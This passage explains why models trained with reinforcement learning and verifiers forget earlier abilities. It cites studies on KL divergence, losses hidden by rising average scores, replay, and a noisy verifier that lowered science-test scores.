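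The training method seems to matter. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning. Models forgot more the further their behaviour on the new task moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and tends to reach a nearby solution, while fine-tuning on answers from other sources can move the model much further.

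The ideal filter described earlier is the extreme case. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/Z), where Z is the acceptance rate. This is 1.6 if 20% of the model's initial attempts are correct and 6.9 if 0.1% are. If forgetting follows this measure, training on harder problems should make a model lose more of its other abilities. On this account, much of the protection comes from training on the model's own answers, and the checker decides which of them to keep.

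Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, found that models in RLVR still lose the ability to solve some problems they had already solved, even as their average score rises. If a model gains 15 problems out of 100 and loses 10, its score rises by five, which hides the losses. Group scoring ignores problems that the model always solves, so training does nothing to preserve those abilities while updates from other problems change the model. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports similar losses in mathematics and programming. Replay, which brings earlier material back into training, reduced the lasting losses and preserved more of the problems that the model could solve when given many attempts.

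Replay alone doesn't determine how good the final model will be. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out that when a model learns several tasks in sequence, the result also depends on how well it learns each new task and how much the tasks help one another.

The clearest case of a check doing harm, cited by Gupta and Joshi, is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that was trained on mathematics with a noisy verifier. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Mistakes in checking one subject can therefore damage a model's performance in another, and a developer who watched only the mathematics scores could miss the decline.

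Some abilities have no such test, and others have one that the training never uses. The OLMo-2 models that trained on their own unchecked text got worse at factual recall, which a proof checker cannot detect. To protect such abilities, developers have to measure them separately and keep suitable material in the training data. Much of that material will have to come from people.
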